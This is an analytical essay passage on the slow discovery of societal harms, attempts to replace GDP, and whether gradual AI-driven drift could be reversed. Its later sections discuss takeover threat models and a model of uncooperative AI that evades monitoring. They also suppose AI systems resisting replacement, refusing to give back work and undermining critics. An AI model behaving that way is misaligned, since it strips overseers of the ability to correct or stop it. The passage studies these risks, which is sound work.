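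One of the better tests of whether social media harms mental health uses Facebook's early years, when it opened to some American colleges before others. Students' mental health got slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, at colleges that had just gained access. But these were college students using a very different product from today's social media. A US National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the research didn't show that social media changed adolescents' health across the whole population. Social media has fairly clearly done serious harm to some teenagers, for example through bullying or material about eating disorders, but researchers still disagree about its average effect and how much of the rise in depression it explains.

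The main difficulty is finding a comparison group, because almost all teenagers grow up with friends who use social media. A teenager who quits alone may feel worse from being left out, even if everyone would be happier without it.

The issue came into the open in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published internal research from Facebook, now called Meta. In one survey, about a third of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. The reports helped start an investigation by state attorneys general (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). At the trial that followed, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company had focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of users' well-being.

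In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, was a substantial factor in harming her. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Jurors in such a case decide what happened to one person, so the verdict provides little evidence about the average teenager.

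In August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to about $17 billion over ten years. That is at most about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue, so the new rules may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and an independent auditor. If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit drops to one hour and the block lengthens. About 30 percent of the money depends on what YouTube and TikTok do. Meta clearly didn't want to be the only platform restricting teenagers' use, much as premise 6 would predict. In October it also settled with a teenager partway through another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused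 Depression* (2026).

Australia went further with a law that, since December 2025, has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Meta says it removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). That figure is a poor measure of children's social media use, because a child can open another account or watch without one. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the first official survey results.

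| Children under 16 | December 2025 | March 2026 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% | 20% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% | 5% |

A separate study of 408 adolescents also found that more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that 15 to 19 percent of adolescents had used a fake account. Daily use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. None of these figures measures mental health, which the law was meant to protect, and the researchers expect its full effects to take years to appear. It is too early to call the law effective, though enforcement may improve.

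### The delays compared

The dates for cigarettes, leaded gasoline and social media refer mainly to the United States, although the best early evidence on cigarettes came from Britain.

| Product | Wide use | First serious warning | Strong evidence | Effective action | Wide use to evidence | Warning to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | About 1920 | 1939 | 1950 | 1964 | 30 years | 25 years |
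| Leaded gasoline | About 1935 | 1925 | 1979 | 1975 | 44 years | 50 years |
| CFCs | About 1960 | 1974 | 1985 | 1987 | 25 years | 13 years |
| Social media | About 2012 | 2017 | Disputed | Too early to say | 14 years so far | 9 years so far |

People eventually recognized and acted on the harm from cigarettes, leaded gasoline and CFCs, as the optimists predict. But strong evidence took 25 to 44 years to appear, even for CFCs. The harm from CFCs was addressed faster mainly because governments acted quickly once they had the evidence.

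It also helped that people agreed outcomes such as lung cancer were bad, and that researchers could look for evidence in death certificates, baby teeth or old ice. A loss of curiosity leaves no such trace, and people would disagree about what counts as one. The effects of social media are similarly hard to define, because they involve friendship, attention and mood, and after 14 years researchers still dispute the basic facts. Such harms will therefore probably take longer to surface than those of cigarettes and lead did.

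### Harms missing from the table

A list like this can include only harms that someone discovered. Suppose twenty harms began in 1950, and ten take 30 years to surface while the other ten take 150. A historian in 2026 would know about only the first ten and report an average delay of 30 years, but the true average is 90. Studying the known cases more carefully wouldn't correct the figure, because the slow ones aren't among them.

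This doesn't show that many undiscovered harms exist. The list also leaves out harms that people found quickly, since histories of hidden dangers tend to focus on the slow ones. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and was withdrawn there in 1961. Doctors noticed because the defects were normally so rare. Optimists can fairly say that many harms surface within a few years, but the cases above can't support the claim that nearly all harms eventually surface, because the list could only include harms that had been discovered.

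### Better instruments and faster change

Future delays may be shorter. Computers can now search millions of health records for the kind of link Doll and Hill looked for by interviewing patients one at a time. Companies also record how people use their products in far more detail than tobacco companies could. Outsiders need access to those records, and the Meta settlement could help. The settlement creates an independent research foundation, according to CyberInsider, and Meta says it will give the foundation data from users who agree to share it. Those users may differ from other users, but the foundation should still make disputes like the one between Haidt and Odgers easier to settle.

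New products also spread faster than they used to, so each year of delay in discovering a harm exposes more people to it. Leaded gasoline took more than ten years to reach most American drivers, while ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people within two and a half years of launching.

Suppose a harmful product spreads steadily through a population over 30 years until everyone uses it, and people discover the harm 40 years after its launch. By then, the average person has used it for 25 years. Suppose a newer product spreads steadily to everyone in 4 years, and better instruments let people discover the harm after 20. The average person has used it for 18 years, so halving the delay has reduced exposure by only 28 percent. If discovery took 27 years, average exposure would be 25 years again, despite the harm being discovered 13 years sooner.

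The calculation assumes that a year of use does the same damage in both cases. An AI system that helps people with most of their work and many of their personal decisions could do more harm in a year than a product that affects one part of life. It could also do much less harm, if its developers fix the worst problems as users report them. But those fixes wouldn't shorten the delay for a harm like lead's, because the children it affected still had above-average test scores and no symptoms to report.

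## Replacing GDP: can a society repair its main measure?

Most governments treat gross domestic product (GDP) as a sign of progress, though economists have known about its faults from the beginning. Cigarettes and leaded gasoline, by contrast, did harm for decades before anyone could prove it. The history of GDP therefore shows how well a society can repair a measure that it already knows to be faulty.

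GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year or a quarter. "Final" means that statisticians count a loaf of bread but don't also count the flour in it. GDP leaves out most unpaid work, so if two neighbours start paying each other for childcare instead of minding their own children, GDP rises although the children get much the same care. It includes the timber from a felled forest but subtracts nothing for the lost forest, and it doesn't show who gets the income. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, warned Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". According to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*, governments still watch GDP more closely than any other number.

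A repair required recognizing the defect, building a better measure, and getting governments to make different decisions because of it. Most attempts have produced a better measure but have changed few decisions that anyone can point to.

### A formula that contains a value judgement

In 1990 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) began publishing the Human Development Index, which scores each country from 0 to 1 on life expectancy, schooling and income, then combines the three scores. At first UNDP used the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. Since 2010 it has used the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the scores' product.

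Suppose a country scores 0.9 for income, 0.9 for schooling and 0.3 for health. Its overall score is 0.70 under the old formula, which takes the arithmetic mean, and 0.62 under the new one, which takes the geometric mean. A country that scores 0.7 on all three gets 0.70 under both, so the two countries tie under the old formula and the second ranks higher under the new one. The choice of formula also affects which improvements raise the overall score most.

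| Scores for income, schooling and health | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.624 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 (better health) | 0.733 | 0.687 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 0.3 (better schooling) | 0.733 | 0.646 |

The two improvements are worth the same under the old formula, but under the new one better health is worth nearly three times as much as better schooling, because this country has neglected health. Which formula is right depends on how far good schooling can make up for poor health, a value judgement that more data can't settle.

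In NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodríguez of UNDP defended the change, arguing that people benefit more from an improvement in something when they have little of it. In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), the World Bank economist Martin Ravallion agreed that the old formula was dubious. He pointed out that critics had objected to it from the outset and that UNDP took twenty years to fix it.

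But Ravallion thought the repair had created a new problem. Under the new formula, an extra year of life expectancy raised Zimbabwe's score by as much as an extra $0.51 of annual income per person, compared with about $8,800 in Qatar. This is because the geometric mean responds to the percentage change in each score. Zimbabwe's income was about $176 per person, and the index gave a score of zero to an income of $163. Zimbabwe's income score was so close to zero that a few extra cents raised it by a large percentage.

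UNDP presumably didn't think a Zimbabwean's life was worth less than a Qatari's. A defender could say that income was Zimbabwe's most urgent need and that the index correctly reflected this. Still, anyone who used the index to choose between a clinic and a factory would have been applying its exchange rate between life expectancy and income. Ravallion warned in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that most users wouldn't realize how much less weight the new index gave to long life in poor countries.

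The index succeeded as a measure, and people in rich and poor countries follow its rankings closely. Its effect on decisions is harder to establish. Brazil's government used a local version around 2001 to choose places for extra social spending, but this direct effect is modest for such a well-known index.

### Commissions and dashboards

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to examine the limits of GDP. In its 2009 report, the commission argued that official statistics should emphasize production less and people's wellbeing more, and should show whether that wellbeing could last. The commission had no power over any budget, so it mainly influenced statisticians.

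Some of that influence reached the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which launched a set of wellbeing indicators in 2011. Its website lets visitors choose how much weight to give health, housing, life satisfaction and other topics. This is a fair way to handle disagreement about what wellbeing is, but different weights produce different scores, so a minister can't be sure which score voters have in mind and can't easily be held to any of them.

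### Laws in Wales and New Zealand

Wales and New Zealand went further and passed laws on wellbeing. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act of 2015 requires public bodies to work towards seven goals, including a healthier and a more equal Wales, and to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations. It also created national indicators and a commissioner who advises public bodies and reviews their work.

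The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, examined the Act's results after ten years. Its report, *Fit for the Future?* (2026), describes pockets of good practice but slow and mixed progress overall. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales had found that the Act was influencing long-term planning but "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". The commissioner, Derek Walker, told the committee that Wales wasn't on track to achieve the seven goals, although public bodies were getting better at applying the Act.

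Several witnesses said it was hard to prove that the Act had caused any particular decision. The best-known candidate is the Welsh government's 2019 decision to cancel a motorway that the then commissioner had opposed. The first minister gave the cost and the environmental damage as reasons. The Act may have made the environmental argument count for more, but a government short of money might have cancelled the road anyway.

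The Act is also rather weak. One professor told the committee that the commissioner had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, about £1 for every £19,000 spent. The committee wants the government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court, and wants any reforms in place before the 2030 election. The duties remain in force for now, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales expects the new Welsh government to set new wellbeing objectives (*Cymru Can The Long View*, 2026).

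New Zealand's law didn't last as long. The government presented its first "Wellbeing Budget" in 2019, and in 2020 it changed the law to require finance ministers to state their wellbeing objectives and explain how these had guided the budget. The Treasury also had to report on national wellbeing every four years. The 2019 budget included a NZ$1.9 billion package for mental health, but much of that money might have come without the new approach, because an official inquiry had called for major changes to mental health services the year before.

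The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) recommended removing the requirements. It quoted a 2024 assessment by Derek Gill, who found that wellbeing budgeting hadn't made "any appreciable practical difference in the actual major budget decisions", apart from a few small programmes. The Treasury had an interest in repeal, which would save it from writing one of its reports, and its own reviewers criticized it for not consulting the public. But it did consider strengthening the requirements instead, by defining wellbeing more precisely and making governments commit to outcomes. It rejected this partly because later governments would be more likely to repeal a stricter law.

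Parliament passed the repeal in the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, which took effect on 1 July and also deleted the words "and wellbeing" from a heading in the older law. Future governments can still set wellbeing objectives.

| Attempt | What it produced | Effect on decisions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 1990 | One score per country | Some use in directing social spending | In use, with a new formula since 2010 |
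| Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi, 2009 | Advice to statisticians | Indirect, through later indicators | Finished, but still influential |
| OECD indicators, 2011 | A set of wellbeing statistics | Little direct evidence | In use |
| Wales, 2015 | Legal duties, indicators and a commissioner | Some change in planning, but not system-wide | In force, with calls for reform |
| New Zealand, 2019–20 | Wellbeing budgets and duties to report | Almost none on major decisions, by one assessment | Legal requirements repealed |

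### The latest repairs

Statisticians calculate GDP by the rules in the System of National Accounts, which the UN Statistical Commission revised in 2025. The new version treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production. Suppose a country produces $100 billion of goods and services in a year, wears out $15 billion of buildings and machines, and uses up $10 billion of its oil reserves. Net domestic product, which subtracts such costs from GDP, would be $85 billion under the old rules and $75 billion under the new ones. GDP is $100 billion under both, so the improvement will have little effect unless people start to follow the net figure.

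In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which includes Stiglitz, to recommend indicators to complement GDP. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, from household income and homicides to loneliness and trust in other people. Close to half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015, so many countries can start with figures they already have.

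The experts couldn't agree on a single headline number. A dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when health improves and trust declines. A single number can, but somebody has to decide how large a gain in health makup for a given loss of trust. UNDP made this kind of choice for its index. The experts considered adjusting average household income for inequality, for instance, but the size of the adjustment would depend on how much a society dislikes inequality.

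Governments are no closer to agreement. According to the United Nations (2026), some want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single index. In November 2026 they resumed talks that should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its national statistics, and Britain tracks 59 wellbeing indicators of its own.

The expert group admits that earlier efforts had limited political influence. It lists New Zealand's wellbeing budgets among the successes it wants other countries to learn from, although Parliament had voted to repeal their legal basis a month before the report came out. The slip is small in a long report, but it suggests how easily people can mistake adopting a measure for using it to govern.

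### Does it matter that GDP survived?

GDP may have survived because it is useful in practice. It comes out every quarter, while several of the expert group's indicators are two to four years late, so a finance minister facing a recession can't wait for them. Countries calculate GDP by common rules, and many laws and loan agreements refer to it.

GDP is also a guide to public finances and jobs. If a government takes 40 percent of GDP in taxes and GDP falls by 5 percent, the government loses revenue worth about 2 percent of GDP, just as more people lose their jobs and need benefits. A minister who cared only about schools and hospitals would still have to watch GDP, because it indicates how many the country can afford.

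This defence depends on people sharing in what the economy produces, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken that link. Suppose GDP is 100 and wages make up 60 of it. If AI doubles GDP to 200 but the share going to wages falls to 20 percent, total wages drop to 40, a third less than before. Growth alone would then no longer be good evidence that most people were doing well.

Critics may also exaggerate how much GDP controlled policy. Governments reduced lead in gasoline and agreed to phase out CFCs without first replacing GDP, and China cut its air pollution while still setting growth targets. In 2020 many governments closed large parts of their economies to slow the spread of Covid-19. Britain's GDP fell by about 10 percent that year, a loss that a government interested only in GDP would have tried much harder to avoid.

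The Sustainable Development Goals are a broader test, since they gave governments many separate targets and no overall score. *UN report shows uneven, insufficient progress on SDGs* (2026) reports that nearly 1 billion people have gained access to safely managed drinking water since 2015, and that new HIV infections fell by 30 percent between 2015 and 2024. But only 36 percent of the targets the UN could assess were on track, and 15 percent had gone backwards. Economic growth probably paid for some of the improvements, so it's hard to tell how many the targets brought about.

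The second reading seems more accurate for goods like clean water, which have their own figures and officials whose job is to improve them. A new headline number would add little for these goods. The long failure to replace GDP is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it first appears, because governments never relied on GDP alone. This is less reassuring for goods that have no figures, such as curiosity. A health ministry can cite deaths when it argues with a finance ministry, but no ministry is responsible for curiosity, and one that was would have no figures to cite.

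### If the scores began to matter

Governments have had little reason to manipulate wellbeing scores so far, because not much depends on them. New Zealand's experience suggests they might first relabel their existing goals as wellbeing goals. In 2024 a new government met its legal duty by declaring that its general policy goals were "also the Government's wellbeing objectives". It did this without falsifying anything or having to change its plans. In Wales, a campaign group complained to the Senedd committee of "tick-box exercises", and a think tank warned of "future-generations washing", in which organizations adopt the Act's language but carry on much as before.

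If budgets or elections depended on the scores, governments might use cruder methods to raise them. Life satisfaction is easy to influence because it comes from a survey question. The economist Angus Deaton found that when interviewers asked Americans about politics first, people rated their lives lower, and the difference was larger than the effect of the 2008 financial crisis. A government that controlled the questionnaire could raise reported life satisfaction by moving one question. Life expectancy is much harder to fake, since someone would have to hide deaths. The schooling part of the Human Development Index is somewhere in between, because it counts years in school and a country can improve it by keeping pupils enrolled whether or not they learn anything.

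Governments can exaggerate GDP too. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of how bright countries are at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. By that estimate, an autocracy that reported growth of 4 percent would have grown by about 3 percent. Democracies probably exaggerate less because opposition parties, journalists and independent statisticians can challenge the figures. Wellbeing scores from surveys would need the same scrutiny, and they would be harder to check because satellites can't measure how satisfied people are.

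A dashboard makes some kinds of gaming harder, because a government that improves one indicator by worsening another has to publish both. But it also gives ministers more good news to choose from. If each of 31 indicators were as likely to improve as to worsen, about 15 would improve each year by chance, and a minister could talk about only those.

Even honestly reported scores could cause drift if enough money depended on them. The UN dashboard measures children's education by the share of pupils who reach a minimum level in reading and maths. A government that tied school budgets to this indicator would give its schools the same reason to neglect other subjects that American schools had under No Child Left Behind.

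## Could a slow drift be reversed?

New Zealand's Parliament adopted its wellbeing duties in 2020 and repealed them in 2026. Laws are fairly easy to reverse, because one vote can restore the old wording. Skills and habits take much longer to restore, and some never come back. The last premise of the argument for drift is that AI will cause changes of this second kind, and that people won't be able to undo them.

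Suppose a school district replaces most of its maths teachers with AI tutors and later regrets it. Going back is possible only if some people can still teach maths or train others to. The district also has to get through several years of worse results while new teachers learn the job, and parents and voters have to want the change, which they will if they think their children are missing something. Stories about AI takeover mostly describe a world where going back has become impossible, but a district could be unable to tolerate the worse results, or stop wanting to go back, while plenty of maths teachers were still looking for work.

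### Five ways to get stuck

Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could make a drift permanent. Among them are collective action problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but anyone who did so alone would lose out, as with the tutoring companies that stopped spending on curiosity. In regulatory capture, people who profit from a system use their money and influence to protect it. People may also sincerely disagree about whether anything is wrong. Clarke expects this debate to be lopsided, because those who think the world is fine can cite rising figures, while critics have only a vague sense that the world could be better.

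The fourth mechanism is dependence and the loss of skills. Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will make the future worse. People would probably fund studies to challenge the result and look for ways to modify the grid, but they wouldn't give up electricity, because that would throw society into chaos.

Finally, the AI systems themselves could oppose a reversal. A system that tries to minimize each day's complaints to the police wouldn't plan a ten-year campaign to defend its position, though it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system with long-term goals could cut funding for research into its replacement or undermine its leading critics.

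According to Clarke, dependence and opposition can make a delay permanent. Rohin Shah agreed in a comment that these were his main reasons for expecting lock-in. Clarke looked for the five mechanisms in three historical cases.

| Precedent | Mechanisms Clarke found | What made it hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Collective action, regulatory capture, ambiguity | Physical changes to the climate |
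| The agricultural revolution | Collective action, dependence | Populations too large to live by foraging, and lost skills |
| The colonization of New Zealand | Collective action, ambiguity, opposition | Settlement, confiscation and war |

Climate change is good evidence that the first three mechanisms cause delay. For example, five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union between 2010 and Clarke's post in 2020. But Clarke points out that the damage is permanent for physical reasons, so the case doesn't show that institutions can't change course. Governments faced similar obstacles with CFCs and overcame them in about 13 years.

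The agricultural revolution shows how people can come to depend on a change. Early farmers may have been less healthy than foragers, with more epidemics, harder labour and a poorer diet, but there were more of them, and they displaced their neighbours. A valley might feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. Once 1,000 people live there, any one family could go back to foraging, but if everyone did, 900 would starve. An irreversible change need not be bad forever, though. Clarke claims that farming made life worse for thousands of years, but few people today would want to reverse it.

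Shah found the colonization of New Zealand the closest match to how he expected AI to go wrong. Most early contact was peaceful, and Māori tribes traded land for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because rivals with guns devastated tribes without them. In 1848, the British bought more than 30 percent of the country for the equivalent of about NZ$225,000 today. Once the British were strong enough, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep control.

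Even this case was partly reversible. In 1998 the government apologized to Ngāi Tahu, the tribe that had sold that land, and paid it NZ$170 million, a small part of what the tribe had lost. The settlers also had their own aims from the start, so the comparison with AI holds only if training gives AI systems aims that conflict with people's, which is a disputed assumption.

Clarke calls these precedents far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where the mechanisms didn't lead to lock-in. Cigarettes are one such case. They had rich defenders and millions of addicted users, and the evidence against them was disputed, yet smoking fell by half in about forty years. But smokers who quit could still do their jobs, and the health ministry didn't depend on cigarettes to operate.

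### Do doctors lose skills when AI helps them?

Endoscopists inspect the colon with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres and compared colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

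That is six fewer patients in every hundred, a large fall in such a short time. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) the result was surprising and suggested overreliance on AI was partly responsible. But the study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

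A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
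|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian trial, neither the experienced nor the inexperienced doctors changed significantly between the first period and the last. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31 percent. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, so they are evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one. However, the Norwegian trial counted polyps, not adenomas. AI also hadn't helped its experienced doctors, so they may have relied on it less. The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

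Learning with AI might even improve doctors' skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, though they studied only six endoscopists. Overall, the evidence that a few months of AI use damages doctors' skills is weak, but none of these studies covers a doctor who has relied on AI for twenty years.

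A profession can also lose skills without any member getting worse, if it stops training new members. Clarke expects this to happen once AI does most of the work, because closing medical schools would save money. A country with 35,000 doctors that lost 1,000 a year to retirement and trained no new ones would have 15,000 after twenty years. If it then reopened its medical schools and training took ten years, it would have 5,000 left when the first new doctors started work. If it waited 25 years, the last experienced doctor would retire just as the first students qualified. The country could therefore reverse course for decades, but each year of delay would make the eventual shortage worse, and the shortage would peak ten years after the decision to reopen the schools.

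Very rapid change would leave less time for skills to disappear. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. After five years, the country in the example would still have 30,000 doctors. Lost skills would then matter less than whether people still controlled the systems they relied on. But the remaining experts might not understand what those systems were doing. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that in the most likely dangerous scenarios, very few humans understand the most important areas.

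### Schools that changed their minds

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These restrictions reversed the districts' earlier moves to allow the technology.

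These restrictions were also fairly easy to introduce, because teachers still know how to run a class without AI, and their pupils' parents all went to school without it. A district that acts in 2046 will have many teachers who learned with AI themselves. It's too early to know whether the current restrictions will last or do any good, since children can use a chatbot at home. New York banned ChatGPT from school devices in January 2023 and dropped the ban that May, so its policy can change quickly in either direction.

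Reversals like these require enough people to want them, and AI could also affect whether they do. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a model learns beliefs from what people write and repeats them to its users, and later models learn from what those users write. Suppose 60 percent of people hold some belief, a model always gives the majority view, and each year a tenth of those who disagree adopt it. After ten years, only 14 percent of people would still disagree, and the next model would learn from much more uniform text, whether the belief was true or false.

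Qiu and co-authors tested the idea with simulations and records of real conversations. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of users' ideas after new versions of GPT came out. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or different tasks. Developers can build models to present several views, which would weaken the loop.

Christiano worries more broadly that a society gets few chances to decide what it values, and he points out in the Filan interview that a society that chose badly would end up content with the result. But contentment doesn't prove that something was lost. People who no longer want to bring back child labour, for example, aren't failing to see a mistake. The best available evidence of whether a change was a loss is probably the opinion of people who have lived both before and after it, and there are fewer of them every year.

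### Are halfway states stable?

A drift lasts only if the world can stay partly under human control for a long time. Carl Shulman doubted this in comments on Christiano's 2019 post. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse much of the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks on sites like Facebook. If people had already lost the power to do this, he thought, they would lose nearly all control. He therefore expected one extreme or the other, though he could imagine a patchwork in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control.

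Another commenter, SoerenMind, objected that an AI that is only somewhat aligned may also aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment. The plan works best if people can check the AI's solutions, but in that case supervising AI would be fairly easy anyway.

Shulman's argument also depends on people recognizing what needs repair. People could see without advanced AI that social media companies were pursuing attention, but it still took years of lawsuits before Meta agreed to new limits for teenagers. An AI system that is really trying to help could point out a neglected good before anyone asks, but whether its owners act on the advice depends on what they would lose by doing so.

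Christiano doubts that people could easily take work back from AI systems. In the interview, he imagines 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems, each as capable as a person. People who distrusted those systems would have nobody else to give the work to, and they might not be sure that anything was wrong. If they tried to take the work back, the systems could refuse. He concludes that people would eventually be unable to undo the change. His default picture is still undramatic. He compares humanity to a very rich person who keeps giving instructions, finds that nothing happens, and can't work out whom to hold responsible.

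Christiano and Shulman disagree less than it first appears, since both think that people who lose control of powerful AI won't get it back. In his comments, Christiano estimated that perhaps about a year would pass between things going badly wrong and an open takeover. Shulman is more confident that people will use the time before that well. If he is right, a slow drift is mostly a problem that people will fix on the way to a much better or much worse outcome.

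### A model of cooperative and uncooperative AI

In 2026, the AI research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model that helps show what this disagreement depends on. The model divides the AI labour that builds future AI into two pools. Cooperative work tends to produce successors that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative work tends to produce successors that evade oversight. Some cooperative work also "leaks", meaning it produces uncooperative systems by accident. Developers monitor for misbehaviour and fix what they find.

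Monitors observe misbehaviour in about 2.5 percent of cases and may miss half of it, so EleutherAI estimates that 5 percent of this AI labour is uncooperative today. With the central settings, that share rises to about 25 percent and stays there. The last column below shows how much each setting would have to change, on its own, to keep the share under 10 percent. EleutherAI admits that this danger threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

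| Setting | Central estimate | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative work | 6.2% | About half as much |
| How well uncooperative work reproduces itself | As well as cooperative work | About 30% less well |
| Monitoring | Covers half of misbehaviour today | About three times as much effort |
| Fixing known problems | Half disappear in about four months | About six times as fast |

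A rough calculation from the model's equations shows why the share settles at 25 percent. Out of 100 units of AI work, 25 are uncooperative and produce 25 more like themselves. Leakage from the other 75 adds nearly 5. Developers catch and fix about 19 percent of the resulting 30 or so, which leaves 24. Some of the work they catch goes to waste, so total output is about 96 units, a quarter of which is uncooperative. Developers fix about 28 percent today, but that figure falls as uncooperative systems find more ways to evade monitoring.

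In this model, a one-off clean-up of uncooperative systems would achieve little in the long run, because their share climbs back to the same level even when it starts lower. People would have to keep up the extra monitoring indefinitely. There is also no single moment when they hand over control.

The estimates are very uncertain. When EleutherAI varied the main settings at random, about 35 percent of the simulated futures stayed under the danger line. The model also assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5 percent. Changing that assumption alone could make a dangerous simulated future safe, so the model is more useful for deciding what to measure than as a forecast.

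The model is also of little use for understanding drift among obedient systems. EleutherAI places gradual disempowerment outside the model's scope. Under the model, a tutoring program that raised quiz scores as its owner asked would count as cooperative even if it made children less curious.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios portray people as too passive. He says that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. Past disruptions also produced resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI.

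Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a technological one. If enough people believe that AI is about to take control, they may stop or redirect its development before that happens.

This is a good criticism of any story in which nobody objects, but people can resist a drift without reversing it. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues think that an automated security force could put a revolt down. People mostly organize around losses they can see, such as jobs, so a strike may do little to restore a good whose loss nobody has noticed. Jedlička also concedes that a gradual decline could go on for a long time before any revolt.

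The paper's point about differences between countries may help the optimists more. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, and Jedlička expects this to continue. If some countries keep human teachers and doctors in charge for longer, others can compare results with them and borrow their experts, which would make a country's drift easier to see and undo.

### Signs that going back is getting harder

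Some warning signs would appear well before reversal became impossible.

| Condition | Signs that people are losing it |
|---|---|
| Possible | Fewer people qualify to do essential jobs without AI; AI systems interfere with attempts to change or stop them |
| Affordable | A service can no longer run for a week without AI; regulators withdraw rules because rivals elsewhere don't have them |
| Still wanted | Few people remember the alternative; opinions become more alike after new models come out |

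Monitoring results would help, but good ones should be only partly reassuring. In EleutherAI's simulations, the chance of staying under the danger line was 35 percent overall. It rose to 60 percent if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's level when AI was doing as much AI development work as humans, and fell to 29 percent if misbehaviour was higher. But every safe path had a dangerous one that looked almost the same. EleutherAI recommends keeping old models and retesting them with new methods, which would show how much the original tests had missed.

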